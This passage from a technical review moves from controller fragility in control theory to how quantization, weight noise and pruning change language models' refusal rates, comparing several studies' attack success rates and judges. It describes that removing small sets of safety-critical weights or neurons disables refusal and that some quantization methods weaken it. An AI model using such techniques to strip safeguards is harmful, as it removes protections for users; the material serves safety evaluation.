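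When a controller has only two gains, the designer can use a graph to find the setting that tolerates the largest change in them. In *On the Fragility of PI Controllers for Time-Delay SISO Systems*, Méndez-Barrios, Niculescu and colleagues do this for controllers that respond to the current error and to its running total. They plot the two gains on a plane, mark the region where the loop is stable, and look for the point farthest from the region's edge. For a chemical reactor, four published settings were between 0.039 and 0.073 from the edge, and the largest possible distance was 0.0925.

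This distance gives errors in both gains equal weight, although the gains differ greatly in size. The best design has gains of −1.742 and −0.0925, so an error of 0.0925 is 5% of one and 100% of the other. For all four published settings, the nearest edge of the stable region was the line where the smaller gain is zero. A designer who expects percentage errors should fit a box into the region instead of a circle, for the same reason that Moreira and Basilio replaced the sphere with a box.

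### The same controller in different numbers

Suppose a digital controller contains the polynomial

z² − 1.8z + 0.81 = (z − 0.9)²,

where multiplying a signal by z means moving one time step ahead. A root λ produces a motion λᵗ, which dies out if λ is less than 1 in size. Both roots here are 0.9. Rounding 0.81 to 0.8 changes that coefficient by 1.2%, and the polynomial becomes

z² − 1.8z + 0.8 = (z − 1)(z − 0.8).

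One root is now exactly 1, so its motion never dies out. In a chain of simple stages like the one described earlier, each of the two stages would store 0.9, and a 1.2% error in one of them would move a single root to 0.911. In general, the polynomial form can become unstable once its two coefficients are each off by 0.005, whereas the stages tolerate errors up to 0.1. The two forms are mathematically equivalent, but their error tolerances differ by a factor of 20, or more than four bits of precision.

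A digital controller can keep an internal state w, updating it to Aw + By after each measurement y and producing the correction Cw + Dy. Replacing A, B and C with T⁻¹AT, T⁻¹B and CT, for any invertible matrix T, relabels the internal state and leaves the relation between measurement and correction unchanged. Engineers call each way of writing the controller a realization. With exact arithmetic, the infinitely many choices of T all give the same closed-loop roots, which engineers call poles. Rounding the matrix entries moves the poles by different amounts in different realizations, because the entries differ.

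Pole sensitivity, the derivative of a pole with respect to a coefficient, measures how far the pole moves per unit of error in that coefficient. For a quadratic with roots λ₁ and λ₂, an error in the constant term moves λ₁ at the rate 1/|λ₁ − λ₂|. The sensitivity is therefore 10 for roots at 0.9 and 0.8, and 1,000 for roots at 0.9 and 0.899. For repeated roots the sensitivity is infinite, and the root moves by the square root of the error, which is why an error of 0.01 caused a shift of 0.1. *Reduction of controller fragility by pole sensitivity minimization* (Whidborne, Istepanian and Wu, 2001) bases a measure of fragility on the sensitivity of the closed-loop poles and looks for the realization that reduces it.

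The sensitivities also give an estimate of the word length, the number of bits the hardware needs. *Optimal finite-precision controller realization of sampled-data systems* (Istepanian, Chen and colleagues, 2000) divides each pole's distance from instability, 1 − |λ|, by the sum of its sensitivities to all the coefficients. The smallest result estimates how large an error every coefficient can have at once without making the system unstable. Each additional bit halves the rounding error, so doubling this tolerance saves one bit. The estimate assumes that poles move in proportion to the error, which is a good approximation only for small errors. The paper uses it because computing the exact tolerance was an unsolved problem.

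Choosing a good realization can greatly increase a controller's tolerance. In *Optimizing Stability Bounds of Finite-Precision PID Controller Structures*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (1999) rewrote a small controller for a simulated steel rolling mill, and their sensitivities imply that the estimated tolerance rose from about 0.002 to 0.009. In *A Search Algorithm for a Class of Optimal Finite-Precision Controller Realization Problems*, Wu, Chen and colleagues raised the estimated tolerance of a larger loop with fourteen poles from 0.00012 to 0.0032, a factor of 27, or nearly five bits. They showed that no realization could raise the estimate above 0.0038.

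Optimizing the whole loop is important. Whidborne and Gu compared four realizations of one controller, using the square root of an index built from squared sensitivities. The original realization was about 2,100 times as sensitive as the best one, and a standard "balanced" realization was 16 times as sensitive. The realization that best protected the controller's own poles was still 640 times as sensitive as the best one, because it ignored how the controller interacts with the plant.

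Wu and colleagues think it would be better in theory to include rounding in the design from the start, but few design methods allow it. Rewriting works on a controller designed by any method, but it can't repair a poor design. The corrected first controller from 1997 would keep its small gain margin in every realization, because all the realizations produce the same output. Neural networks can similarly be rewritten without changing their output, as in the earlier example of two weights that multiply each other.

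### Does optimization have to cost tolerance?

Requiring a controller to tolerate errors can never improve its best achievable score on the original goal, but any loss can be tiny. Near a smooth minimum, the cost function rises with the square of the distance from the optimum, so small moves away from it add very little. In the one-variable example, designing for a 10% error instead of none moves the gain from 2.41 to 2.44 and raises the cost function by less than 0.01% when the gain is exact. In *Fragility and robustness of the control system*, He, Rao and colleagues attribute fragility to the design criteria, as Moreira and Basilio did.

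In 1999, the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle proposed a broader link between optimization and fragility, which they called highly optimized tolerance. They argued that systems optimized to withstand expected disturbances become very sensitive to unexpected ones and to design flaws. One of their models was a forest with firebreaks placed where sparks were most likely to land.

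Suppose 99% of fires start in region A and 1% in region B, and the damage from a fire is 1 divided by the share of firebreaks in its region. An equal split of firebreaks gives an average damage of 2. The best split puts 91% of them in A and reduces the average to 1.2. If fires later become equally common in both regions, average damage rises to 6.0 with the optimized split but stays at 2 with the equal split.

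This effect depends on limited resources and on a design tuned to particular odds. A planner who allowed for changes in those odds would divide the resources more evenly, so the fragility comes from leaving such changes out of the optimization. The model mainly concerns changes in the surroundings, whereas the controller dispute was about errors in the controller's own settings.

*Fragility and Controllability Tradeoff in Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Favaretto and colleagues, 2018) proves a trade-off between how well a network tolerates changes to its own weights and how easily it can be controlled. The network has n linked variables, each changing at a rate that is a weighted sum of all the variables, and a matrix A holds the weights. The network's stability radius r is the size of the smallest change to A that makes it unstable, so a small r means a fragile network. Outside inputs act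 directly on only m of the variables. A matrix called the controllability Gramian describes how easily these inputs can steer the network, and larger eigenvalues mean that steering takes less energy.

With a single variable, x′ = −ax + u, the trade-off is plain. The stability radius is a, because an error of that size cancels the decay. The Gramian is 1/(2a). A variable that returns quickly to rest is safe from errors in its weight, but for the same reason it takes a lot of energy to move. For a whole network, they prove that

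average eigenvalue ≤ (m/n) · (1/r) · (1 + 4‖A − Aᵀ‖/(3πr)),

where ‖A − Aᵀ‖ measures how much the influence between pairs of variables differs in the two directions.

Two chains of variables, each steered from one end, illustrate this. In the first chain, only the first variable has damping, which makes disturbances die out. This chain is equally easy to steer at any length, but its stability radius shrinks as it gets longer. In the second chain, every variable has damping. As this chain gets longer, its stability radius stays at 0.5, but it becomes harder to steer.

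The formula sets an upper limit on how easy a robust network can be to steer, but a fragile network can also be hard to steer. The limit tightens as the network grows only if the number of steered variables stays small and the asymmetry stays bounded. Strong asymmetry loosens it. The stability radius also allows for changes to any entry of A, including entries for links that don't exist in the real network, so it may be much smaller than the error from ordinary wear or rounding that would cause failure.

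Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in simulations in *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks*. When an algorithm rewired model ecosystems to increase the total abundance of species, the networks became more responsive and more fragile. Model lines of vehicles also became more responsive and more fragile as their speed rose. In networks stabilized by LQR controllers, fragility and responsiveness rose and fell together as the penalty on control effort varied.

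The theorem requires linear dynamics and defines performance as how easily a system can be steered. A language model's accuracy or refusal rate is neither a Gramian nor a stability radius, so the theorem doesn't establish whether training a model to perform well necessarily makes its refusals fragile.

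## Random noise and quantization

Random noise is the simplest weight perturbation to study because it has no preferred direction. If noise weakens refusal more than it weakens other abilities, safety behavior is fragile to weight changes in general. If only quantization does this, the damage comes from the particular rounding errors it introduces.

### The safety basin

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024), Peng and colleagues chose a random direction d in the weight space of Llama-2-7B-chat, an open model from Meta with safety training, and measured the ASR at θ + αd for a range of values of α. The ASR stayed at its original level throughout a region around the model, which they called the "safety basin". Earlier research had shown that fine-tuning easily breaks refusal, which suggested that any step away from the original weights might make the model less safe. Peng and colleagues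 found a safety basin in each of the four open models they mapped and reported that larger models have wider ones.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes a step-like collapse in safety at the edge of the basin, with little decline before it. The paper estimates a basin's size by averaging the safety margin over 100 random directions.

Such an average can hide a few dangerous directions, as in the earlier example of a model with ten curved directions among a million flat ones. *AsFT* (2025) reports that the basin is much narrower in some directions than in others. A model stays safe when its weights move far along the line between its unaligned and aligned versions, but it becomes unsafe after a short move in a direction associated with harmful training. The basin therefore shows that refusal tolerates typical random changes, but it does not show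 whether other abilities tolerate them better.

### Noise and rounding in one model

Liu and colleagues compared the effects on refusal and on other abilities in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Besides task accuracy and the three ASR scores, they measured perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 8 equally likely tokens.

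| Change | Perplexity | Task accuracy | ASR, HarmBench classifier | ASR, Llama Guard 3 | ASR, refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 67.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 4-bit weights | 9.0 | 65.3% | 21.0% | 18.3% | 22.8% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 13.9 | 56.0% | 25.7% | 37.0% | 41.3% |
| Weight noise, σ = 1 | 10.4 | 64.9% | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |
| Weight noise, σ = 1.5 | 13.9 | 62.3% | 15.7% | 15.3% | 21.7% |
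| Weight noise, σ = 2 | 20.8 | 59.9% | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |

Rounding the weights to 4 bits nearly doubled the attack success rate (ASR), as measured by the HarmBench classifier, but raised perplexity by only 9%. The strongest noise multiplied perplexity by 2.5 but raised the ASR to only 16.7%. This looks like strong evidence that rounding affects refusal in a way that noise doesn't.

The other two scoring methods give the opposite order, with more harmful answers under the strongest noise than under 4-bit weights. The 4.3-point gap on the HarmBench classifier is also small. The percentages are consistent with a set of 300 prompts, and with that many prompts the gap would be about 1.4 standard errors.

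The weakest noise makes a better comparison because it lowers task accuracy by almost the same amount as rounding the weights to 4 bits. By all three scoring methods, the rate of harmful answers is 6 to 7 points higher after rounding than after adding this noise, a difference of 2 to 2.5 standard errors. The methods score the same responses, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate experiments. Still, rounding probably did hurt refusal more than noise in this model, for about the same loss of accuracy.

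That extra harm disappears when the activations are also rounded. When Liu and colleagues also added noise to the activations, at 10% of their normal spread, task accuracy was 56.9% and the HarmBench ASR was 25.7%. Rounding both weights and activations gave an accuracy of 56.0% and the same ASR.

The scale of the weight noise is unclear, so it is hard to say more. Liu and colleagues describe the noise as absolute, meaning that its standard deviation σ is the same for every weight, whatever the weight's size, but they don't state the unit of σ. It can't be the same unit as the weights, because most weights in such a model are a few hundredths or smaller, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 would overwhelm them. The scale also seems to vary between experiments. Two versions of their second model, Alibaba's Qwen2-7B, both have a perplexity of 7.64 without noise, but at σ = 2 their perplexities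 are 22.5 and 12.4.

A fair test would give each weight random noise of the same size as its rounding error. If this noise harmed refusal less than real rounding does, the pattern of the errors, not their size, would explain the extra harm. Kaya (2026) used matched perturbations of this kind and, according to *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026), traced changes in refusal at 4 bits to the specific rounding error.

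Qwen2-7B's attack success rate on HarmBench changed little with quantization or random noise. It was 29.7% originally, 27.7% with 4-bit weights, and between 24.9% and 31.4% with noise.

### How quantization chooses its errors

The basic method places evenly spaced grid points across the range of a group of weights and moves each weight to the nearest one. If the largest weight in the group has size α and each weight gets b bits, the distance between grid points is

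s = α/(2^(b−1) − 1),

and no weight moves by more than s/2, as *When Bits Break Recourse* (2026) sets out. Suppose α is 0.14. With 4 bits the step is 0.02, so a weight of 0.034 becomes 0.04 and the largest possible error is 0.01. With 8 bits the step is 0.0011 and the largest error is about 18 times smaller.

A single large weight can make the grid too coarse for the rest of its group. If the group also contained a weight of 1.4, the 4-bit step would grow to 0.2, and every weight between -0.1 and 0.1 would round to zero. Engineers therefore use small groups, often of 128 weights, and store a separate scale for each group.

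Rounding to the nearest point minimizes the error in each weight separately, but the model's behavior depends on the outputs of whole layers. GPTQ, a widely used method, therefore tries to preserve those outputs. Engineers run some sample text, called calibration data, through the model and record each layer's inputs X. GPTQ then looks for rounded weights Ŵ that make

‖WX − ŴX‖²

small, where W holds the original weights. It rounds the weights in sequence and, after each one, adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to cancel the error.

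For example, suppose two weights are both 0.4, their inputs are always equal, and the grid contains only whole numbers. The correct output is 0.8 times the input. Rounding each weight to the nearest whole number gives 0 and 0, so the output is always 0. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0 and adds the missing 0.4 to the second, which becomes 0.8 and rounds to 1. The output error falls from 0.8 to 0.2 times the input, although the second weight has moved further than it would under simple rounding. GPTQ works out which errors can cancel from the matrix XXᵀ, which measures how strongly inputs occur together. This matrix is the "approximate second-order information" mentioned in the summary of GPTQ in *Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026).

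Errors that cancel on the calibration text may not cancel on other text. For example, *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (Twagirayezu and Mitra, 2026) compressed Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits with GPTQ. With Wikipedia passages as calibration data, the model's accuracy on a medical exam with four options per question stayed at 53%. With 128 of the exam's own training questions instead, accuracy fell to 27%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

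AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) protects the weights whose inputs tend to be large, because errors in those weights change the output most. It multiplies those weights by a factor before rounding and divides their inputs by the same factor, which leaves the product unchanged, as with the rescaled pairs of weights described earlier. On a grid with steps of 0.02, a weight of 0.033 rounds to 0.04, an error of 0.007. If the weight is first doubled to 0.066, it rounds to 0.06. Halving the input then makes the weight act like 0.03, an error of 0.003. Doubling halves the error on average, as long as the larger weight does not increase the step size for its group.

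GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a program that many people use to run models on laptops. Its "k-quants" divide the weights into small blocks with their own scales and give some parts of the network more bits than others. According to Ferrara, the scheme assigns the bits by measuring errors on capability data. Builds can store more bits per weight than their labels indicate. Two builds labeled 3-bit averaged 4.01 and 4.31 bits per weight. In a build labeled 2-bit, the largest group of weights had 2.13 bits each, while the output layer had 4.53.

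None of these objectives includes refusal, although some newer methods add it. Compression can therefore preserve a model's performance on average text well and still change its answer to a harmful request. Rounding may also erase a weight change from training that is small compared with the grid spacing.

### Studies that disagree

Several studies in 2026 measured ordinary quantization, without trying to provoke harmful answers from the compressed model in particular. Kadadekar tested 45 quantized checkpoints of six models with 1 to 7 billion weights, 34 in GGUF formats and 11 in 4-bit AWQ or GPTQ. In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) tested nine models from six families with 8-bit GPTQ and 4-bit AWQ. They also varied the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, and had six models judge about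 322,000 responses.

Twagirayezu and Mitra tested five models with 7 or 8 billion weights, three of them trained for medicine, on 450 harmful medical requests. Agnihotri and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, using both AWQ and plain rounding in groups. Ferrara tested two larger models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B, in a series of GGUF formats. That study mainly tests whether a model asked to continue an article challenges a stereotype in it, but it also includes direct harmful requests.

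| Study | Models | Format, about 4 bits | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadadekar | 6 models, 1–7 billion weights | GGUF (Q4_K_M) | Judged refusal changed by at most 2.7 points |
| Kadadekar | The same | AWQ, GPTQ | Refusal fell 12 to 68 points in 7 of 11 checkpoints with quality intact |
| Prasad and Pal | 9 models | AWQ | ASR unchanged or lower in 7; rose from 18.5% to 36.0% in SmolLM3-3B |
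| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 4-bit weights | ASR rose from 10.7% to 21.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2-7B | 4-bit weights | ASR fell from 29.7% to 27.7% |
| Twagirayezu and Mitra | Qwen2.5-7B | GPTQ | Refusal fell from 37.3% to 30.7% |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | AWQ | ASR fell from 14.7% to 11.0% |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Plain rounding | ASR rose from 14.7% to 19.0% |
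| Ferrara | Qwen3.6-27B | GGUF, 5.2 bits measured | Refusal stayed between 98% and 100% |

The results agree better at 8 bits. In Kadadekar's 8-bit GGUF checkpoints, judged refusal changed by at most 2.6 points. Twagirayezu and Mitra found that no multiple-choice score fell by more than 1.9% of its original value, and they recommend 8 bits as a default. The studies disagree about 4 bits, where *Silent Alarm* (2026) also notes that compression can weaken or strengthen refusal.

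### Size, starting safety and method

Smaller models generally lost more of their safety behavior when quantized. In Kadadekar's tests of AWQ and GPTQ, refusal fell by 62 and 68 points respectively in Llama-3.2-1B, by 23 and 21 in Llama-3.2-3B, and by 16 and 12 in Mistral-7B. Plain 4-bit rounding raised the attack success rate by 21 points in Qwen3-1.7B and by 4 in Qwen3-4B. Ferrara's much larger models barely changed when quantized to as few as 4 bits. But size can't explain why Liu and colleagues' two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, moved in opposite directions, or why Llama-3.2-1B kept nearly all its refusals in a 4-bit GGUF format and lost most of them with AWQ.

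Prasad and Pal suggest that a model's starting safety matters. In their tests, the clear deterioration was concentrated in SmolLM3-3B, which started with the weakest safety. This is plausible, because if a model only narrowly refuses many requests, a small change could make it answer them. Other results don't fit this pattern. Liu and colleagues' Llama model was much safer than their Qwen model before rounding, yet only the Llama model became less safe. In the clinical study, Meditron-7B refused just 10.2% of requests before compression and 7.3% after, which is a large proportional loss but a difference of only about 13 requests out of 450.

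The harmful and harmless results don't sort by quantization method either. AWQ was among the worst formats in Kadadekar's tests, but it left seven of Prasad and Pal's nine models no less safe, and it was the safest format that Agnihotri and colleagues tried on Qwen3-4B. GGUF files labeled 4-bit usually store more than 4 bits per weight, which gives them some advantage over AWQ and GPTQ. But a shortage of bits can't explain the difference, because Kadadekar's lowest GGUF setting, labeled 2-bit, changed judged refusal by at most 16 points, while AWQ changed it by up to 57.

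### When the quality score goes up

Among Kadadekar's worst checkpoints, the quality score of Llama-3.2-1B rose by 8.3 points with AWQ and by 8.5 with GPTQ. Gains this large need an explanation because compression discards information.

The quality score, BERTScore, measures how closely an answer resembles a reference answer by comparing numerical representations of their words. A model can raise its score by matching the reference more closely in length or style, without being more useful. It could also raise its score by refusing fewer harmless requests, since a refusal doesn't resemble the reference answer. A general loss of caution would then explain both the higher score and the fall in refusals. Measuring how often the model refuses harmless prompts could test this explanation.

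Differences in software could also have affected the AWQ and GPTQ results. Kadadekar ran the GGUF checkpoints in Ollama and prepared the others with separate libraries for AWQ and GPTQ. The baselines appear to come from the GGUF series, and for two of the six models the baseline was the highest precision available rather than a 16-bit version. If the programs formatted prompts differently, the AWQ and GPTQ results would combine the effects of rounding and formatting. Chat models learn to refuse in a particular format, with markers showing where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Without those markers, a model may simply continue the text.

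The near-identical gains fit this explanation. AWQ and GPTQ choose their rounding errors differently, so it would be odd for both sets of errors to improve the score by almost the same amount and cut refusal by similar amounts. A 3-bit GGUF version of the same model gained only 1 point. However, Qwen2.5-7B did not combine intact quality with lost refusal under AWQ or GPTQ, so any formatting fault did not affect all models equally. Running the unquantized models through the same libraries with the same prompts would show whether rounding caused the losses. Until then, the losses of 12 to 68 points are good evidence that those checkpoints were unsafe when run with those programs, but weaker evidence that 4-bit rounding was the cause.

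Other scores rose for different reasons. In the clinical study, the medical model Med42-8B improved by 9.3% on open-ended conversations after 4-bit compression. The model graded its own answers, and Twagirayezu and Mitra consider the gain a likely artifact. Qwen3-1.7B scored 3 points higher on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, in the same 4-bit format that left it barely able to write coherently. Compression may have partly erased some popular misconceptions, making the model less likely to choose the wrong answers.

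### Judges and broken text

A badly damaged model can appear perfectly safe or completely unsafe, depending on the judge. When Liu and colleagues cut both the weights and activations of Qwen2-7B to 4 bits, its perplexity rose from 7.6 to 3,232, and its output was effectively nonsense. The attack success rate was 0% according to the HarmBench classifier, which looks for harmful content, and 72% according to Llama Guard 3. It was 100% according to the phrase matcher, because the nonsense contained no refusals.

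Milder damage can mislead judges too. Ferrara asked models to continue an article that opened with a stereotype. The 2.8-bit version of Qwen3.6-27B repeated the opening without continuing it in 26% of its answers, and the 2.3-bit version did so in 53%. One judge, Claude, initially marked 123 of these repetitions as endorsements of the stereotype, while the other, Gemini, marked none. Ferrara then added a separate category for repetitions.

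In Kadadekar's tests, the checkpoints whose refusal rates fell the most also produced longer refusals with more varied openings. Phrase matching misses more refusals of this kind, so it probably overstated the loss. For one 4-bit version of Mistral-7B, the refusal rates from phrase matching and the model judge differed by 65 percentage points.

The losses of 12 to 68 points seem to come from phrase matching, since they include a GPTQ drop of more than 51 points, the largest drop the judge found. A 51-point drop is still large. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabeled 11,470 responses, agreed with the first on 90% of them, and left every checkpoint in its original category. The choice of judge therefore affects the size of the losses Kadadekar reports, but the losses aren't just an artifact of that choice.

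Incoherent text does explain much of the result for Qwen3-1.7B. Its ASR rose from 57% to 78% with plain 4-bit rounding, but 42% of its answers were incoherent by the repetition check described earlier. With AWQ, the same check flagged only 8% of answers, and the ASR rose by less than 4 points.

### Is a four-point change more than chance?

Agnihotri and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on 300 prompts. Plain rounding to 4 bits raised the number of harmful answers from 44 to 57, which increased the attack success rate (ASR) by 4.3 percentage points. If we treat the two runs as independent, the standard error of the difference is 3.1 points, and a difference at least this large in either direction would appear by chance about one time in six. In the same table, AWQ, another quantization method, lowered the ASR by 3.7 points, which should count as a benefit if the first result counts as harm.

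Comparing the models prompt by prompt gives a sharper test. If b prompts changed from refusal to compliance and c changed the other way, then b − c is 13 here. If rounding has no effect on average, the standard error of that difference is √(b + c). The rise in compliance passes the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors only if 43 or fewer prompts changed in total. The published percentages give b − c but not b + c.

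That sum can be large even when the weights haven't changed. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B's decisions flipped between runs at a rate of 5.1% at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1. On 300 prompts, these rates correspond to about 15 and 71 changes. A net shift of 13 would look very unusual with 15 changes, but not with 71. Prasad and Pal found similar instability, which reached 53% in the most vulnerable models at temperature 1 even when the average ASR changed little. They found no sign that quantization and temperature systematically worsened each other's effects.

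A larger test suggests that the rise in Qwen3-4B is real. Agnihotri and colleagues used 426 prompts from the same benchmark and a different judge, and measured an ASR of 35.9% before rounding and 44.1% after, a gap of 2.5 standard errors. The model's ASR before rounding was 14.7% in the smaller test and 35.9% in this one, which shows how much the judge and the prompt format matter. A study that didn't pair the results for each prompt would need about 1,200 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 14.7% to 19.0%.

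The evidence for the other main results varies in strength. The rise in Llama-3-8B is about 3.5 standard errors on 300 prompts. Kadadekar's refusal rates are consistent with a set of 220 prompts, and at that size even the smallest of the seven losses, 12.3 points, is at least 2.5 standard errors. The fall in Qwen2.5-7B's refusals of medical requests is 2.1 standard errors, but it was the largest of several changes the study examined, so some of it may be chance. Prasad and Pal had about 2,000 responses for each combination of model, precision and temperature, so the doubling in SmolLM3-3B is very unlikely to be chance. Small samples can explain many of the changes of a few points in either direction, but not these larger ones.

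### Does refusal fail before other abilities?

Comparing the loss of refusals with the loss of accuracy within each compressed model gives mixed results. Llama-3-8B is the clearest case of refusals being more fragile. With 4-bit weights, it lost 11.6% of its refusals and 3.6% of its correct answers on the eleven tasks. Guessing accounts for some of its correct answers. If guessing would score 40% on average, the model lost 8.8% of its score above chance, so the gap is smaller but remains.

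In the clinical study, compression affected the refusal rates of two models in opposite ways. Qwen2.5-7B lost 17.8% of its refusals but only 1.2% of its correct answers on the medical exam. Llama-3.1-8B refused 5.6% more often, while its score on open-ended medical conversations fell by 23%. Twagirayezu and Mitra conclude that robustness in accuracy and robustness in safety are independent. Their accuracy figures need some caution because Llama scored 17.8% on one of the multiple-choice tests before compression, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A problem with answer formats is a more likely explanation for that score than a lack of knowledge.

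Agnihotri and colleagues provide the best comparison that uses written answers on both sides. With plain 4-bit rounding, the share of ordinary harmless user prompts that Qwen3-4B handled successfully fell from 66.0% to 57.7%, a relative loss of 12.6%. Its refusals fell by 5.1%, and its performance on a set of explicit, carefully written instructions fell by only 1.2%. The largest loss, 19%, was on a different safety test, which measures whether the model goes along with requests to deceive. It resisted 57.3% of these requests before rounding and 46.3% after. A single safety score would hide the difference between this loss and the smaller drop in refusals.

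Qwen3-1.7B lost 48% of its refusals in the same format, but it also lost 78% of its correct programs and 58% of its correct answers to written mathematics problems. The model was breaking down in general, and refusal was not unusually fragile there.

Ferrara compressed two large models past that point and found that different abilities failed in each. When continuing an article, the 2.8-bit version of Qwen3.6-27B repeated the opening a quarter of the time, but it still refused at least 98% of direct harmful requests. The 2.2-bit version of Gemma-4-31B avoided stereotypes in nearly every multiple-choice question, as before, but refused 5.7 points fewer harmful requests and challenged stereotypes in articles 28 points less often. A test limited to direct refusals would have missed most of the damage in both models. Ferrara tested no version between 2.8 and 4.0 bits, so where these behaviors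 start to fail is unknown.

A related kind of compression shows that whether refusals or general language ability degrade first depends on the model. A model stores intermediate results for the text so far in a key-value cache, which operators can quantize without changing the weights. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested this on eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B answered 15.2% of the harmful requests it had previously refused, although its perplexity rose by only 3%. Llama-3.1 lost only 1.7% of its refusals with a 3-bit cache, even though its perplexity climbed to 31.

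## Pruning

Pruning sets some weights to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, whereas quantization changes almost every weight slightly. Pruning's effect on refusal therefore depends heavily on which weights it removes.

### How engineers choose what to remove

Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero. This works well if all of a network's inputs are about the same size, but in large language models a few are about 100 times larger than the rest, as Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*. Their method, Wanda (pruning by weights and activations), scores each weight by

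S = |W| · ‖X‖,

where |W| is the size of the weight and ‖X‖ is the size of its input, measured on a sample of text.

Suppose a neuron has weights of 0.2 and 0.8, and their inputs are 10 and 1. Magnitude pruning removes the 0.2, which changes the output by 2. Wanda gives the weights scores of 2 and 0.8, so it removes the larger weight and changes the output by only 0.8.

Wanda compares each weight only with the others that feed the same output, and removes the same share of weights from every such group. After half the weights were removed, without retraining, LLaMA-2-7B's average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 59.7% to 56.2% with Wanda and to 51.1% with magnitude pruning. LLaMA-2-70B lost almost no accuracy with Wanda.

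Neither score accounts for refusal. Sun and colleagues calibrated Wanda on 128 passages of web text, and the choice of text affects which abilities the pruned model keeps. *Think Before You Prune* (2025) reports that calibrating on mathematical reasoning instead of pretraining text improved a pruned model's accuracy on hard mathematics by 7.1% to 8.4%.

### Removing weights because refusal needs them

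Researchers also prune to find where in a network a behavior resides. They remove the weights that refusal seems to depend on and check whether the model still refuses, which tests whether safety is concentrated in a few weights. Ordinary compression tests whether pruning damages safety by accident, because the engineer removes the weights that seem least useful, without targeting refusal.

The best-known evidence that safety behavior is concentrated in a small part of a model comes from Wei and colleagues, who in 2024 looked for parts of Llama-2-chat that mattered for refusal but much less for ordinary tasks. These parts made up about 3% of the weights, or about 2.5% when counted in ranks, the independent directions in a weight matrix. Removing them raised the attack success rate from near zero to over 90%, and Wei and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild.

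That description fits the result of removing ranks better than the result of removing weights. In the 7-billion-weight model, removing 2.4% of the weights raised the attack success rate to 92% and lowered average accuracy on six tasks from 58% to 51%. Guessing would score about 37.5%, so the model lost about a third of its score above chance. Removing a few ranks raised the attack success rate to 71% and left accuracy at 58%.

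Random removal is much less selective. When Wei and colleagues removed 10% of the weights at random, accuracy fell below 50% and safety also declined noticeably. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) compared switching off a set of safety neurons with switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers. Safety fell much further without the safety neurons, but the score on a mathematics test was 69.2 in both cases.

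Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, removed whole neurons and channels from two models. They compared the effects of removing the units most specific to safety with those of removing units that seemed redundant. The ASRs below are for tests without a system prompt, the standing instructions an operator can place before a user's message.

| Model | Units removed | Share of units | Accuracy, six tasks | ASR |
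|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | None | 0% | 58.3% | 18% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Safety-critical | 1.3% | 56.9% | 84% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Redundant | 14.8% | 55.5% | 19% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | None | 0% | 61.2% | 29% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Safety-critical | 1.4% | 57.6% | 93% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Redundant | 6.6% | 60.8% | 24% |

In Llama-2, removing eleven times as many redundant units barely affected refusal. However, Li and Kim used harmful prompts as well as ordinary text to decide which units were redundant, so their method, unlike ordinary compression, was designed to spare refusal.

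### The odds of hitting the safety weights

Suppose refusal depends on 3% of a model's weights, and an engineer removes 20% of all weights at random. The model loses about 20% of the weights used for refusal and about 20% of those used for arithmetic or grammar. These proportions would be the same if refusal depended on 1% or 30% of the weights.

Pruning by score changes the odds. Let m be the share of safety weights among the weights removed. The fraction of all safety weights that the model loses is then

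m × 20% / 3%.

Suppose safety weights make up 3% of a model's weights, and pruning removes the 20% of all weights with the lowest scores. If safety weights also make up 3% of the removed weights, the model loses 20% of its safety weights, as it would with random removal. If safety weights tend to have low scores and make up 6% of the removed weights, the model loses 40% of them. If they tend to have high scores and make up only 1%, it loses about 7%. Ordinary pruning therefore threatens refusal in particular only if the method tends to give safety weights low scores.

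When refusal depends on only a few weights, random pruning can be less likely to break it, even though those weights can be easy to remove deliberately. Suppose refusal fails if any one of k essential weights is removed. If pruning removes 20% of all weights at random, the chance that all k survive is 0.8^k, which is 51% for three weights, 11% for ten and about 2 in 10 billion for a hundred. Real networks have more redundancy than this example assumes.

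*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), a survey, argues that because safety is a tiny part of what a model learns, pruning algorithms give the weights behind it low scores and remove them, while the model can still write fluently. Wei and colleagues' result doesn't establish that safety weights score low. They looked for safety weights outside the group most important for ordinary tasks, and a weight can be outside the top few percent without being in the bottom half.

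### What ordinary pruning does to refusal

In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) removed half the weights of Llama-2-7B-chat and tested it on 100 harmful requests. The accuracies below are averages over five tasks. The unpruned model's average comes from Li and Kim's scores on the same tasks.

| Llama-2-7B-chat | Accuracy | ASR |
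|---|---|---|
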